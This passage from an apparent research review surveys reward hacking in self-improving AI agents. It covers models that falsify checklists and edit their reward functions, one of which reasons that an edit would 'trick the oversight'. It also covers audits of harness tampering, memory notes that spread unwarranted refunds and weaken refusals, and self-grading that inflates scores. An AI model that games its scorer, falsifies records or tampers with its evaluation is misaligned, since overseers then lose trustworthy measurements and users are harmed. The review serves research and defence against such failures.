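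On the fourth task, gpt-4o-mini never gamed the checklist in about 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. The larger gpt-4o did so in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, the rate for the models other than gpt-4o-mini rose to as much as 97%, and more capable models tended to need fewer rounds. The strongest models had small samples, with 32 runs for each of two versions of o1. All the models are now about two years old.

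These rates mostly measure false reports. The paper's introduction describes success on the fourth task as editing the checklist, but according to its appendix, the false statement alone earns the reward, and the researchers tracked checklist edits separately. The model therefore gives the reward function false information, like a support agent who fills in the customers' satisfaction forms.

Reflection alone never led gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini to edit the reward function. gpt-4o-mini did so only after the researchers trained it on data produced with reflection. For each task in turn, they let the model attempt the task, kept the attempts that earned enough reward and trained the model on those. In two of three training runs, the trained model occasionally edited its reward function on the first attempt, without reflection. In one transcript, it reasoned that the edit would "trick the oversight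 into giving me a higher score".

When the researchers collected the training data from single attempts instead, no model edited its reward function. This comparison is weak because they stopped a training run if a task produced fewer than ten successful examples. Only one single-attempt run completed all four training tasks, compared with two runs that used reflection. Even in those two runs, models very rarely edited their reward function.

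The setting also gave models an unusually strong incentive to game, because they could earn a high reward no other way. Every example selected for training therefore involved gaming, whereas in a working loop honest changes can also earn high rewards. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but note that Denison and colleagues found similar results with a reward that also considered honest and helpful behaviour. The experiments show that models can find these edits, but give little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

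Wang and colleagues cite several later studies in which agents working on more realistic tasks disabled checks, leaked answers or falsified intermediate results. One is *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning work. These studies examine cheating within one task, while Wang and colleagues' own audit of self-improving systems also covers edits that later versions inherit.

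### What the audit counts

Their term "harness tampering" covers a wide range of faulty edits, and each case gets two labels. The first is the role of the affected code. Execution code runs a version of the agent, evaluation code scores or judges its outputs, and selection code chooses which versions to keep. Recording code saves versions and results, and propagation code supplies them to later rounds. The role depends on what the code does, not on which component contains it.

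The second label is the obligation that the edit violates. There are seven, shown here with invented examples from the support desk.

| Obligation | What must be true | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | The scorer counts any reply as a solution |
| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened | The results file shows 100% after a score of 50% |
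| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the procedure for a calculation or decision | The scorer regrades failed tickets until they pass |
| Authorisation and access | Actions and resources stay within permitted limits | The agent reads tickets reserved for the final test |
| Protected artefacts and state | Protected objects keep their required content | The agent rewrites the trusted answers |
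| Provenance | Each item belongs to the right version, run and source | A new version receives its parent's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | The average leaves out the 20 hardest tickets |

Change D from the support-desk example writes 100% into the results file, which violates representational fidelity in the recording role. Wang and colleagues use the same classification for an edit that changes a score after the evaluator has calculated it.

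Wang and colleagues describe harness tampering as a change that raises measured performance without a matching gain in ability, but a change can receive their label without raising the score or, as noted earlier, being intended to cheat. For example, a new version that receives its parent's score may look better or worse than it is, so a count of findings can include cases where the score was not inflated.

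### Testing the auditors

Real patches are not labeled to show which edits are faulty, so Wang and colleagues added their own faults. They took recorded changes from the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. A language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, then wrote one to five pairs of edits for each change. Both edits in a pair belonged at the same place in the code and appeared to do the same job, but only one violated an obligation. For example, one edit might average the scores of all tasks, while the other averaged only the scores of tasks that finished.

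Because GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the harmless edits too, the pairing makes it harder to pass the test by recognising that model's style. A simple classifier trained on the wording of the edits did little better than chance, which suggests that the wording contained few clues about which edits were harmless. The test set contained 1,765 samples for one task and 1,801 for another, and people checked a subset of the data.

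In the first task, the auditor saw the whole patch and had to judge particular lines. In the second, it had to find the faulty lines itself, which is closer to a real audit.

| Auditor | Correct when shown the lines | Planted faults found unaided | Planted harmless edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% |
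| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on similar samples | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The best models judged about nine in ten samples correctly when they were told where to look, but finding the faults was harder. Training raised the share of faults the small Qwen model found from 48.2% to 83.4%, mainly because the trained model flagged nearly everything.

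Explaining a fault was even harder than finding one. GPT 5.6 Luna found the fault and named the right role in only 40.2% of cases, or roughly 54% of the faults it found. It named the right obligation for about 61% of the faults it found. This matters for any claim about where in a loop the tampering occurs.

Wang and colleagues chose Luna to audit the real records because of its price. One run of the fault-finding test cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol. Luna is in the same model family as Sol, which wrote the planted faults, so it may be better at finding those than naturally occurring ones. The table shows no clear family advantage, though, since Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Sol.

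### How often Luna flagged real changes

The audit covered the main runs of five systems. Three of them had supplied material for the test. The other two were ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs new agents, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne does not evolve its own harness, but its agents can change the workspace where they carry out their tasks.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Total findings | Prominent role |
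|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Execution, 42% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | Evaluation, 59% |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | Recording, 30% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | Execution, 41% |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | Evaluation, 38% |

The systems also differ in which obligations they violate. Violations of procedure make up half of the findings in HyperAgents and 41% in ADAS, while provenance violations make up 48% in AFlow. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 27% of findings concern records that do not match what happened and 22% concern missing items. Wang and colleagues conclude that an audit looking for only one kind of tampering would miss much of what happens in other systems.

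The rates in the table are best read as rates of suspected gaming. Luna's false-positive rate of 6.3% applies to a single planted edit, whereas the percentages for the five systems apply to whole rounds, and each harmless edit in a round is another chance for a false flag. The 6.3% also excludes the loop's original edits, which nobody had labelled, so flags on them were not scored as right or wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand but do not report in their main text what share proved correct.

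Luna probably missed some real faults too, since it missed about a quarter of the planted ones. If its false-alarm rate per round were the same for every system, that rate could be no higher than AFlow's 18.3%, and most of the findings in ADAS would have to be real. But patch sizes may differ between systems, and a larger patch gives an auditor more to flag. Rates per changed line would help separate real faults from the effect of patch size, but the published rates are per round.

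It is also unclear how much the flagged edits raised any agent's score. Removing them from a final agent and retesting it would be one way to find out. Without such a test, the best available evidence is how well the agents do on other benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that run did not use, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

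An edit that only falsified a SWE-bench result would probably not double a score on Polyglot, so at least some of the improvement must be real, even though Luna flagged 63.1% of the rounds in that system. This fits an audit that mostly caught careless or faulty code, and perhaps a few edits that inflated a score.

### Which evaluation code the agents edited

Of the 425 findings for HyperAgents, 59%, or about 250, concern evaluation, which makes its result look worse than the others. But Zhang and colleagues state that the official evaluation was fixed, with the evaluator and task data outside the editable code. If so, none of the flagged edits changed the scoring code that decided an agent's official result.

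The agents did write a good deal of evaluation code for their own use. One built a performance tracker that saved every generation's score and compared the average of the latest five with the average of the previous five. Another addition checked for lopsided answers in a task where the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. At one point the agent was predicting acceptance for 99% of the papers and was right only 49% of the time. The check revealed this, and after the agent corrected it, accuracy rose to 63%.

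Code of this kind turns outputs into measurements, so it has the evaluation role under the audit's definitions, even though it belongs to the agent. The flagged evaluation edits most likely affected these internal measurements, but this is an inference, because the audit's main text does not list the files involved. Luna also had difficulty naming the right role, so some of the 250 findings may not concern evaluation at all.

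A faulty internal measurement can still do harm, because the agents consult their saved scores when they plan the next change. A tracker that left out failed runs would make a poor approach look promising, and the loop might pursue it for many rounds. The official evaluator would still score the resulting agents by the original rules, so the harm would mainly be wasted effort rather than a false result.

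Zhang and colleagues reserved a set of test tasks that the agents never saw, and the scores on these tasks support this milder reading. On paper review and robot reward design, the average test score rose from 0.030 for the initial agent to 0.532 for the best agents. They acknowledge that reserving these tasks does not rule out gaming on the training tasks, but such gaming would not explain the rise in test scores.

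The boundary is less clear in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The paper's main safety discussion limits self-modification to the agent's own Python code, but its ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses" to the permitted scope. Many of the flagged edits concern recording. In the main runs, a benchmark scored the agents on the code they produced, so an edit to an agent's log would not normally change its score. But it could affect the next proposal, because each parent bases its proposal on its own logs.

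In the hallucination experiment, the scorer read the agent's log, and replacing a few lines of logging code was enough to produce a perfect score. An edit that is harmless under one scorer can therefore inflate the score under another. Anyone who adds a measurement to a loop needs to know which of the measurement's inputs the agent can already change.

### Flagged edits in the winning lineages

The final best agents had an average of 5.2 inherited findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the two figures mentioned earlier. The average was 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow, where some of the final agents had none. The records of ADAS do not show which agent descended from which, so the researchers could not trace its lineages.

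Simple inheritance could produce these totals even if selection did not favour tampering. HyperAgents averages 0.94 findings per round, so a lineage of five or six typical changes would accumulate 5.2 if nothing removed the findings. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, three typical changes would reach 3.5, and in AFlow two would produce slightly more than 0.3. AFlow's clean record is therefore partly due to its low rate per round, as well as its shorter runs.

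If a loop favours tampering, its winning lineages would have more findings of tampering per change than the branches that died out. The published averages do not show this comparison. The records of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* and HyperAgents should allow it, because both systems keep an archive of unsuccessful agents that still run.

Even without such a preference, an inherited edit is hard to undo. If the operators find one in round 80 that dates from round 5, they can delete it from the final agent, but later changes may depend on it. They can instead return to the last clean ancestor and lose 75 rounds of work. If the edit affected the scores, deleting it is not enough, because the loop used those scores to decide which agents became parents. The operators would have to rescore the old agents to find out whether the loop had followed the right branch.

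## Gaming through stored notes, skills and prompts

A loop can also game its scorer without changing the judging rules, the scoring code or the recorded score. If a shortcut earns a high score once, the loop may save it as a rule, and the agent then repeats the shortcut on later tasks.

### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

The best-known early case comes from Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat began in 1976 and described in a 1983 paper. Eurisko used heuristics (rules of thumb), some of which governed how it used and changed the others. It became famous for designing the fleets that won a national championship of the space war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. The second win relied on a loophole in the rules that let players destroy their own ships.

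Each heuristic in Eurisko had a numerical worth, which the program raised when the heuristic helped produce a valuable discovery. Lenat reported that one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, although he couldn't see at first what it did so well. He found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery.

The heuristic gave false information to the rule for giving credit, which itself never changed. This makes it reward tampering through the input, but the heuristic was an ordinary working rule, one of many in the store.

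Lenat found such tricks hard to block, because heuristics with full access to Eurisko's code could change any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code out of their reach. Protecting the credit system's code stops heuristics from rewriting it, but they can still earn credit in ways its designer didn't intend.

### From one episode to a stored rule

Today's agents mostly store their working rules as ordinary text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the usual design. After each task, the agent condenses what it did and the feedback it received into a short note E, and adds the note to a memory M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}. For a new task x, it retrieves a relevant subset of notes, M(x), and gives the model both, so the output is

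y = π_θ([x; M(x)]).

The model's parameters θ stay fixed, so everything the agent has learned has to act through the retrieved notes. On the support desk, a shortcut could spread in five steps:

1. An episode scores well. The agent refunds a customer whose headset arrived broken, and the customer rates the conversation 95 out of 100.
2. The agent writes a summary. It records that a refund led to a high rating, but leaves out that the headset was broken.
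3. The loop stores the summary as a general rule: offer a refund early to resolve a complaint.
4. A new case retrieves the rule. Another customer asks how exchanges work, and the similar wording brings the rule into the prompt.
5. The behaviour spreads. The agent offers a refund, the customer is pleased, and the loop saves another success.

The summary leaves out the condition that made the refund reasonable. After the fifth step, every unnecessary refund adds a well-rated example to the memory, so the loop generates its own evidence for the rule.

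Stored notes can lose their context, as in a prompt that Zhao and colleagues reproduce from a household robot simulation. One note, titled "Locate the Target Object Before Interaction", still mentions the desk lamp from the episode it came from. The prompt also includes a note that unnecessary steps are tolerable if the main task succeeds. Both are reasonable advice for switching on a lamp, but here they accompany an instruction to pour water on an alarm clock and turn the clock on, and neither gives a reason to stop.

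Feedback can have a similar effect without a permanent store. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues used the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where a language model optimises an objective during use and causes harmful side effects. In one of their examples, an agent that tried to increase engagement on Twitter could see how its earlier tweets had performed, and its later tweets became more engaging and more toxic. That agent needed its past tweets in view, but a rule store would make what it had learned available in every later session.

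A bad rule can enter or stay in the store for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Example on the support desk | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong generalisation from honest success | A refund that was right for a broken headset becomes the answer to every complaint | The episode deserved its score, but the rule is too broad |
| A shortcut that pleases the user or grader | Customers give high ratings to refunds they aren't entitled to | The episode did not deserve its score |
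| A rule that promotes itself | A note tells the agent to read it before every ticket | The rule's place in the store doesn't reflect its usefulness |

### Shortcuts that please the rater

The clearest recent example of a loop learning to get high ratings is a customer service simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". In the simulation, one copy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct played the customer and another played the service agent for 100 rounds. In each round, the customer made a request, the agent chose an action, and a rater gave a score and comments, which went into the agent's memory.

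Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe answers jumped. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The size of the jump is uncertain because each test had only ten queries, but the logs link it to that refund.

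To test more models, Shao and colleagues also wrote the memories themselves, for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model three successful and three failed past interactions, followed by a new query. The memories favoured actions that had earned good ratings but would harm the user or the business in the new case. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

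Seven models gave unsafe answers an average of 71.8% of the time with the memories and never without them. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The contrast with no memory is strong evidence that models will follow a bad precedent. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would create one, because the researchers chose the precedents. The prompt also pushed the models towards the shortcut. In the service cases, it defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had succeeded.

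The simulated desk shows an agent building its own precedents, but the raters in such simulations can be harsh on honest answers. The rater prompt in the paper's appendix, written for a sales conversation about a drone, gives 0.9 to 1.0 only if the seller lies about a missing feature, and at most 0.2 for an honest answer. An agent that learns from this rater that lying works is right about how it is scored. The fault is in the scoring rule, and the agent's memory carries it into later conversations.

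Real customers are presumably less perverse, but according to the write-up of a later version of this test, severe failures may leave no feedback at all. For example, if patients who recover after false reassurance leave good ratings and those who become seriously ill leave none, the memory would make reassurance look safer than it is.

### What an outside supervisor changed

That later version has 41 cases in the same four areas, again with six memories supplied by the researchers. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test models that had trained themselves on coding and mathematics problems. During this training, a model alternates between proposing problems and solving them, and a program checks the answers. The model's new habits are therefore stored in its weights, but the test measures how it responds to written memories.

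The experiment compared ordinary self-training with two alternatives. One added a fixed set of safety instructions to the prompt throughout training. In the other, ANCHOR, a separate language model reviews the problems, plans, reasoning, answers and test results. This supervisor identifies faults but does not supply corrections, and the system adds a summary of its comments to the prompt for later training steps. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model resisted the bad precedent.

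| Self-trained model | Before self-training | After | After, with fixed instructions | After, with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| AZR-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| AZR-Coder-7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| AZR-Coder-14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| R-Zero-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

Self-training made five of the six models more likely to follow the bad precedent, although none of the training concerned refunds or medical advice. The supervisor did better than the fixed instructions for every model, but for the four AZR models the margin was only one or two of the 41 cases, each worth about 2.4 percentage points. For the two R-Zero models, the margin was about six and twelve cases.

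Most of the models' weakness was there from the start. Before self-training, they resisted every bad precedent in finance and at least 80% in medicine, but only 20% to 40% in customer service and 0% to 50% in sales. They were weakest where the shortcut directly pleased the customer. For R-Zero-8B, self-training cut resistance in finance from 100% to 40%. Training with the supervisor kept it at 100% and raised resistance in sales from 10% to 60%.

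The supervisor had little effect on the models' other abilities. R-Zero-8B's average coding score was 64.6 with it and 65.5 without it, and the mathematics scores were almost equal. Each training step took about 11% longer with the supervisor. Comments on the test results mattered most: without them, performance fell by an average of 14.3% across five measures in the two models that Shi and colleagues examined. The supervisor still provided most of the benefit when it reviewed only 30% to 40% of the material.

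The R-Zero-8B result calls for caution because the supervisor's instructions already describe the pattern in the test. They define reward hacking as illogical overcompensation to satisfy past preferences, give unnecessary freebies as an example, and mention a refund in their advice on wording. The experiment therefore shows that warnings about a known shortcut can carry over from coding practice to customer service. It is unknown whether the supervisor would help against a shortcut its instructions don't list. The supervisor also ran only during training and never checked the memories in the test, so the result is not evidence about reviewing notes before an agent stores them.

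### What honest success teaches

Stored rules can also cause harm even when they come only from legitimate episodes. Zhao and colleagues gave agents based on seven language models memories from harmless tasks only, such as navigating websites or handling household objects, then tested the agents on harmful requests. In one setup, where the agents drew on a fixed collection of workflows, they carried out harmful requests more often in all 21 pairings of model and benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from carrying out 17% of harmful browser tasks to 23%, and from 30.1% of dangerous household tasks to 39.0%.

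Longer prompts alone can make a model less reliable. To check for this, the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful browser tasks that agents carried out in a second setup, where they kept adding memories as they worked.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
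| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions had little effect, so most of the increase must come from what the memories contain. The control may be slightly biased toward this conclusion, because GPT-4o wrote the extra text and could add clarifications and constraints, which might encourage caution.

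Three annotators examined cases where memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the memories gave advice on carrying out actions, either generic steps or ones that become dangerous in certain settings, such as lighting something. The memories described how to finish tasks but rarely when to refuse them. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format, so the agent had been safe without them partly because it was incompetent.

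Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which distilled lessons from three rounds of work on ordinary software problems. With these lessons in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write malware, down from 99.4% before, and its rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The prompt also presented the lessons as experience from successful software engineering, and this framing may explain part of the drop in refusals.

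Skills stored as code can carry a mistake from a harmless task into a risky one. In a test with 25 pairs of tasks, agents could write a tool for the first task, such as unpacking an archive, and reuse it for a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in an average of 65.5% of cases. The stored tool was unsafe in 34.5% of cases, and in the other 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. It isn't clear how many of these failures were due to storage, because the main results don't compare these agents with agents that wrote new code for the second task.

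A stored workflow can cause similar problems even if it contains no lesson or tool that looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues audited, to optimise a workflow for coding problems. The best version generated three answers and combined them in a step that tended to choose the most detailed one. This makes sense for programming exercises, but the most detailed answer to a malware request was often the most harmful, and refusals of such requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

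None of these agents cheated to earn its scores on harmless tasks, so the results are better evidence of overgeneralisation than of reward hacking in the usual sense. They fit Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking only if the stored rules raise the measured score while making the agent worse by the designers' full standard, which includes refusing harmful requests. A loop that scores only harmless tasks would keep such rules because the damage would not affect the score.

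### Rules that promote themselves

Neither Shao and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a note that increased its own chance of retrieval the way Eurisko's heuristic increased its own worth. The refund habit comes closest, because refunds lead to good ratings, which lead to more refunds. But those ratings came from the rater, and the agent did not credit the habit with another rule's success.

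A weaker version of Eurisko's problem can occur without self-reference. Suppose the support desk judges each note by the share of tickets solved when the agent retrieves it. One note says to greet customers by name, and the agent happens to retrieve it for 100 password resets. It solves 90 of these with or without the note. Another note, about billing disputes, raises the number solved from 20 to 40 out of 100.

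The first note has a success rate of 90% but adds no solved tickets, while the second has a success rate of 40% and adds 20. A store that keeps the notes with the highest success rates will discard the useful one. Like Eurisko's heuristic, the greeting note is credited with results it didn't produce, although it never alters a record. The service prompt in the experiments of Shao and colleagues similarly showed the past success rate of each action, but not whether the action had caused the success.

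### Would pruning or expiry solve the problem?

Lin and colleagues point out that operators can delete a bad note exactly, whereas they can't precisely undo a change to a model's weights. A loop could therefore remove rules that perform poorly and let the rest expire after a set time. This would help with outdated or useless notes and keep the prompt short. The experiments described here mostly measure what happens as rules accumulate, so the case for or against deletion has to rest on reasoning about the mechanism.

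Pruning rules by score does not remove a shortcut that pleases the rater. On the simulated service desk, refunds got excellent ratings, so a pruner using those ratings would keep the refund rule and might discard an honest explanation of the returns policy. Lin and colleagues make the related argument that a dangerous tool tends to stay in the library once it has proved useful.

Expiry doesn't depend on the score, but the loop can learn the same rule again. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of producing a well-rated but undeserved refund, and the store deletes every rule after 30 rounds. On average, the refund rule is absent for 50 rounds and then present for 30, so it is active about 37.5% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because the agent gives more refunds while the rule is active, and each one can produce a new note with a later expiry date, so the behaviour may never stop.

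Overgeneralisation also makes pruning difficult, because there may be no bad note to remove. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, each memory was harmless on its own, yet agents that retrieved seven or nine at a time behaved less safely than those that retrieved one or three. This suggests that limiting how many notes the agent retrieves would help more than searching for faulty ones. Waiting did not help. Over more than 800 steps of harmless work, the share of harmful web requests that an agent based on Qwen3-32B carried out rose from about 52% to more than 55%, and it never returned to its starting level.

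Deletion can also remove notes that make the agent safer. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, agents carried out fewer harmful requests, but they also completed fewer harmless ones. A pruner that measures success on ordinary tasks would detect only the second effect and discard the refusals. If harmful requests are rare, a refusal with an expiry date might also be removed before the next harmful request arrives.

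A milder option is to keep the notes but have agents rely on them less. Shao and colleagues told agents to use memories only for reference and to decide each case independently. This reduced unsafe answers in the 40 hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost.

Pruning would work better if the loop measured what each note contributes. It could run the same tickets with and without a note and compare the results, which would expose the greeting note. The refund rule would still pass, because refunds do raise customer ratings. To catch it, the loop would have to judge answers by something other than those ratings, such as whether company policy allowed each refund.

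## When the loop writes its own grading criteria

The support desk needs a criterion other than customer ratings to catch the refund rule. Some designers let the loop write that criterion and expect it to improve its scoring along with its work.

### Why designers allow it

Many tasks have no ready-made measure. A loop that writes code can run unit tests, which check a program's output automatically, but a loop that writes analyst reports has no comparable check. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies fill this gap by hand. Developers who use Anthropic's managed agents write a rubric for a separate grader, and OpenAI's Codex has a person demonstrate each workflow once. The paper's system, Double Ratchet, is designed to automate this work.

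It is sometimes easier to measure how well a system judges work than how well it produces it. Iacob and colleagues point out that reviewing papers and grading proofs have benchmarks, while writing a paper or a proof has none. A loop can learn to predict the human decisions in such a benchmark, then use what it learned to score its own papers or proofs.

A fixed test also stops showing which of two versions of an agent is better once the agent passes nearly every case. In *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026), Alex Iacob argues that a fixed test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it", so the agent can't improve beyond what the test detects. Rubrics have the same problem. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a prompt for generating new grading criteria that lists existing criteria as too broad if nearly every run met them in the latest round.

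### When a model's own grade becomes its reward

In the simplest arrangement, one model both does the task and grades the results, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, 2024). Training the model therefore also changes how it grades. More accurate grading improves later training, but if the model comes to favour some fault when grading, later training rewards that fault. Iacob and colleagues cite evidence of such drift as a reason to check every new evaluator against outside data.

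Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, work out when an agent gains by manipulating its own measurement. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what the evaluator observes. They assume that one action, available in every state, always produces an observed reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most r < 1 on average.

An agent that manipulates at every step collects 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn, where γ again discounts each further step. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

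1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

If honest work earns at most 0.8, for example, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward by taking one honest step. A model that writes its own grade easily meets the conditions, because it can always write 1. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. It shows what an optimal agent would do, but not whether training will produce that behaviour. If honest work can also earn 1, cheating is no longer strictly better.

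Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the Control arm, the reward was an external score. In the Honest arm, the models also graded their own answers, but the external score still set the reward. In the Selfgrade arm, a model's own grade was its reward. The Honest and Selfgrade arms used the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from control over the reward, not from self-grading itself.

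On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade arm rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy in the Control arm was about 0.20. The paper defines grade inflation as average self-grade minus average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. For film reviews, the figures were about 0.20 and roughly zero or below.

The 0.55 probably overstates the models' natural overconfidence. Accuracy on summaries means a ROUGE score, which counts the words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary may share few of them. A model that reasonably gave such a summary 0.75 would look badly overconfident. The gap of 0.37 between the two arms is better evidence. Llama unsurprisingly learned little in the Selfgrade arm, where nothing rewarded a correct answer. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating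 its grades, so an operator who spot-checked its answers might wrongly conclude that its grades were reliable too.

A model can exploit a judge in subtler ways than writing a high number. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) bases the reward on an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution, so the model has to get favourable answers. When a model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose at first. Much later in training, accuracy fell sharply while reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Its reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the task.

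Giving the evaluator the true answer for either 10% or 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping training early also prevented it, but the evaluator was still vulnerable to the same trick. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar exploit in models trained to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. Such a model can insert praise for itself into its predictions to get a higher score from the judge. The remedy includes a rule-based check that supplies part of the reward independently of the judge.

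### A stricter judge that cannot see the outcome

A natural response is to use a stronger and more sceptical judge. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a website to increase signups. A simulator on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach computed signups from features such as page size, number of steps and text length.

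The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second used a stronger model, which read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject any change that lacked good evidence. The third kept a change only if the simulator's count rose. They ran each method three times, with six changes per run, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

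| Who decides | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest average signups | Final average signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0%, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although 56% of them brought no gain or a loss. In one run that relied on self-report, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, which are all commonly recommended for such pages. Signups fell to 91, but the loop recorded all six changes as improvements.

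The stronger judge accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. For example, it approved a new banner with a list of benefits, but the banner made the page heavier and reduced signups by 23. On another task, where success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, the same judge made no such errors. The self-reporting agent still accepted useless changes half the time.

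This suggests that the judge was strict enough but lacked information, although the study's design somewhat exaggerates the problem. The judge applied ordinary advice about web pages and had no information showing that the invented simulator would penalise it. It might have done better with real customers. In at least one case, it was arguably right to disagree with the simulator: it rejected removing email verification because this would only add unverified signups, while the simulator counted the removal as a gain. The study is also a small pilot with one agent model.

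A judge whose errors all go in one direction can do even more damage to a loop's stored rules. *The Blind Curator* (2026) argues that language models tend to pass certain kinds of failure, such as a confident misquotation. A loop that uses such a judge stops receiving the evidence that should lead it to retire a bad skill. A loop that writes its own criteria also needs that evidence, and the systems described next differ mainly in where they get it.

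### How Double Ratchet builds a metric

Double Ratchet relies on the idea that people can often recognise a fault even when they can't define good work. Its metric combines small detectors that each look for one kind of fault and report a fault, report no fault or abstain. Some detectors inspect the output, some run it, and some send a language model one narrow question about it. Each task starts with 9 to 11 handwritten detectors, and the loop adds more.

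The loop combines detectors into metrics with logical operators. A metric can fail an output if any detector finds a fault, only if all do, or if at least K do, and it ignores detectors that return no result. One metric for Python code combined a check for crashes, a check against the specification and a check that the program returned its answer instead of only printing it. A pass means only that the metric found no fault. Zhang and colleagues prefer detectors that follow fixed rules because a language model used as a judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

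Each task has three separate sets of cases.

| Set | Size | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 59 to 73 | Outputs without labels | Practising skills and finding gaps in the metric |
| Anchor | 10 | Trusted reference answers | Choosing between metrics |
| Locked test | 40 to 48 | The best available test or rubric | Measuring the result |

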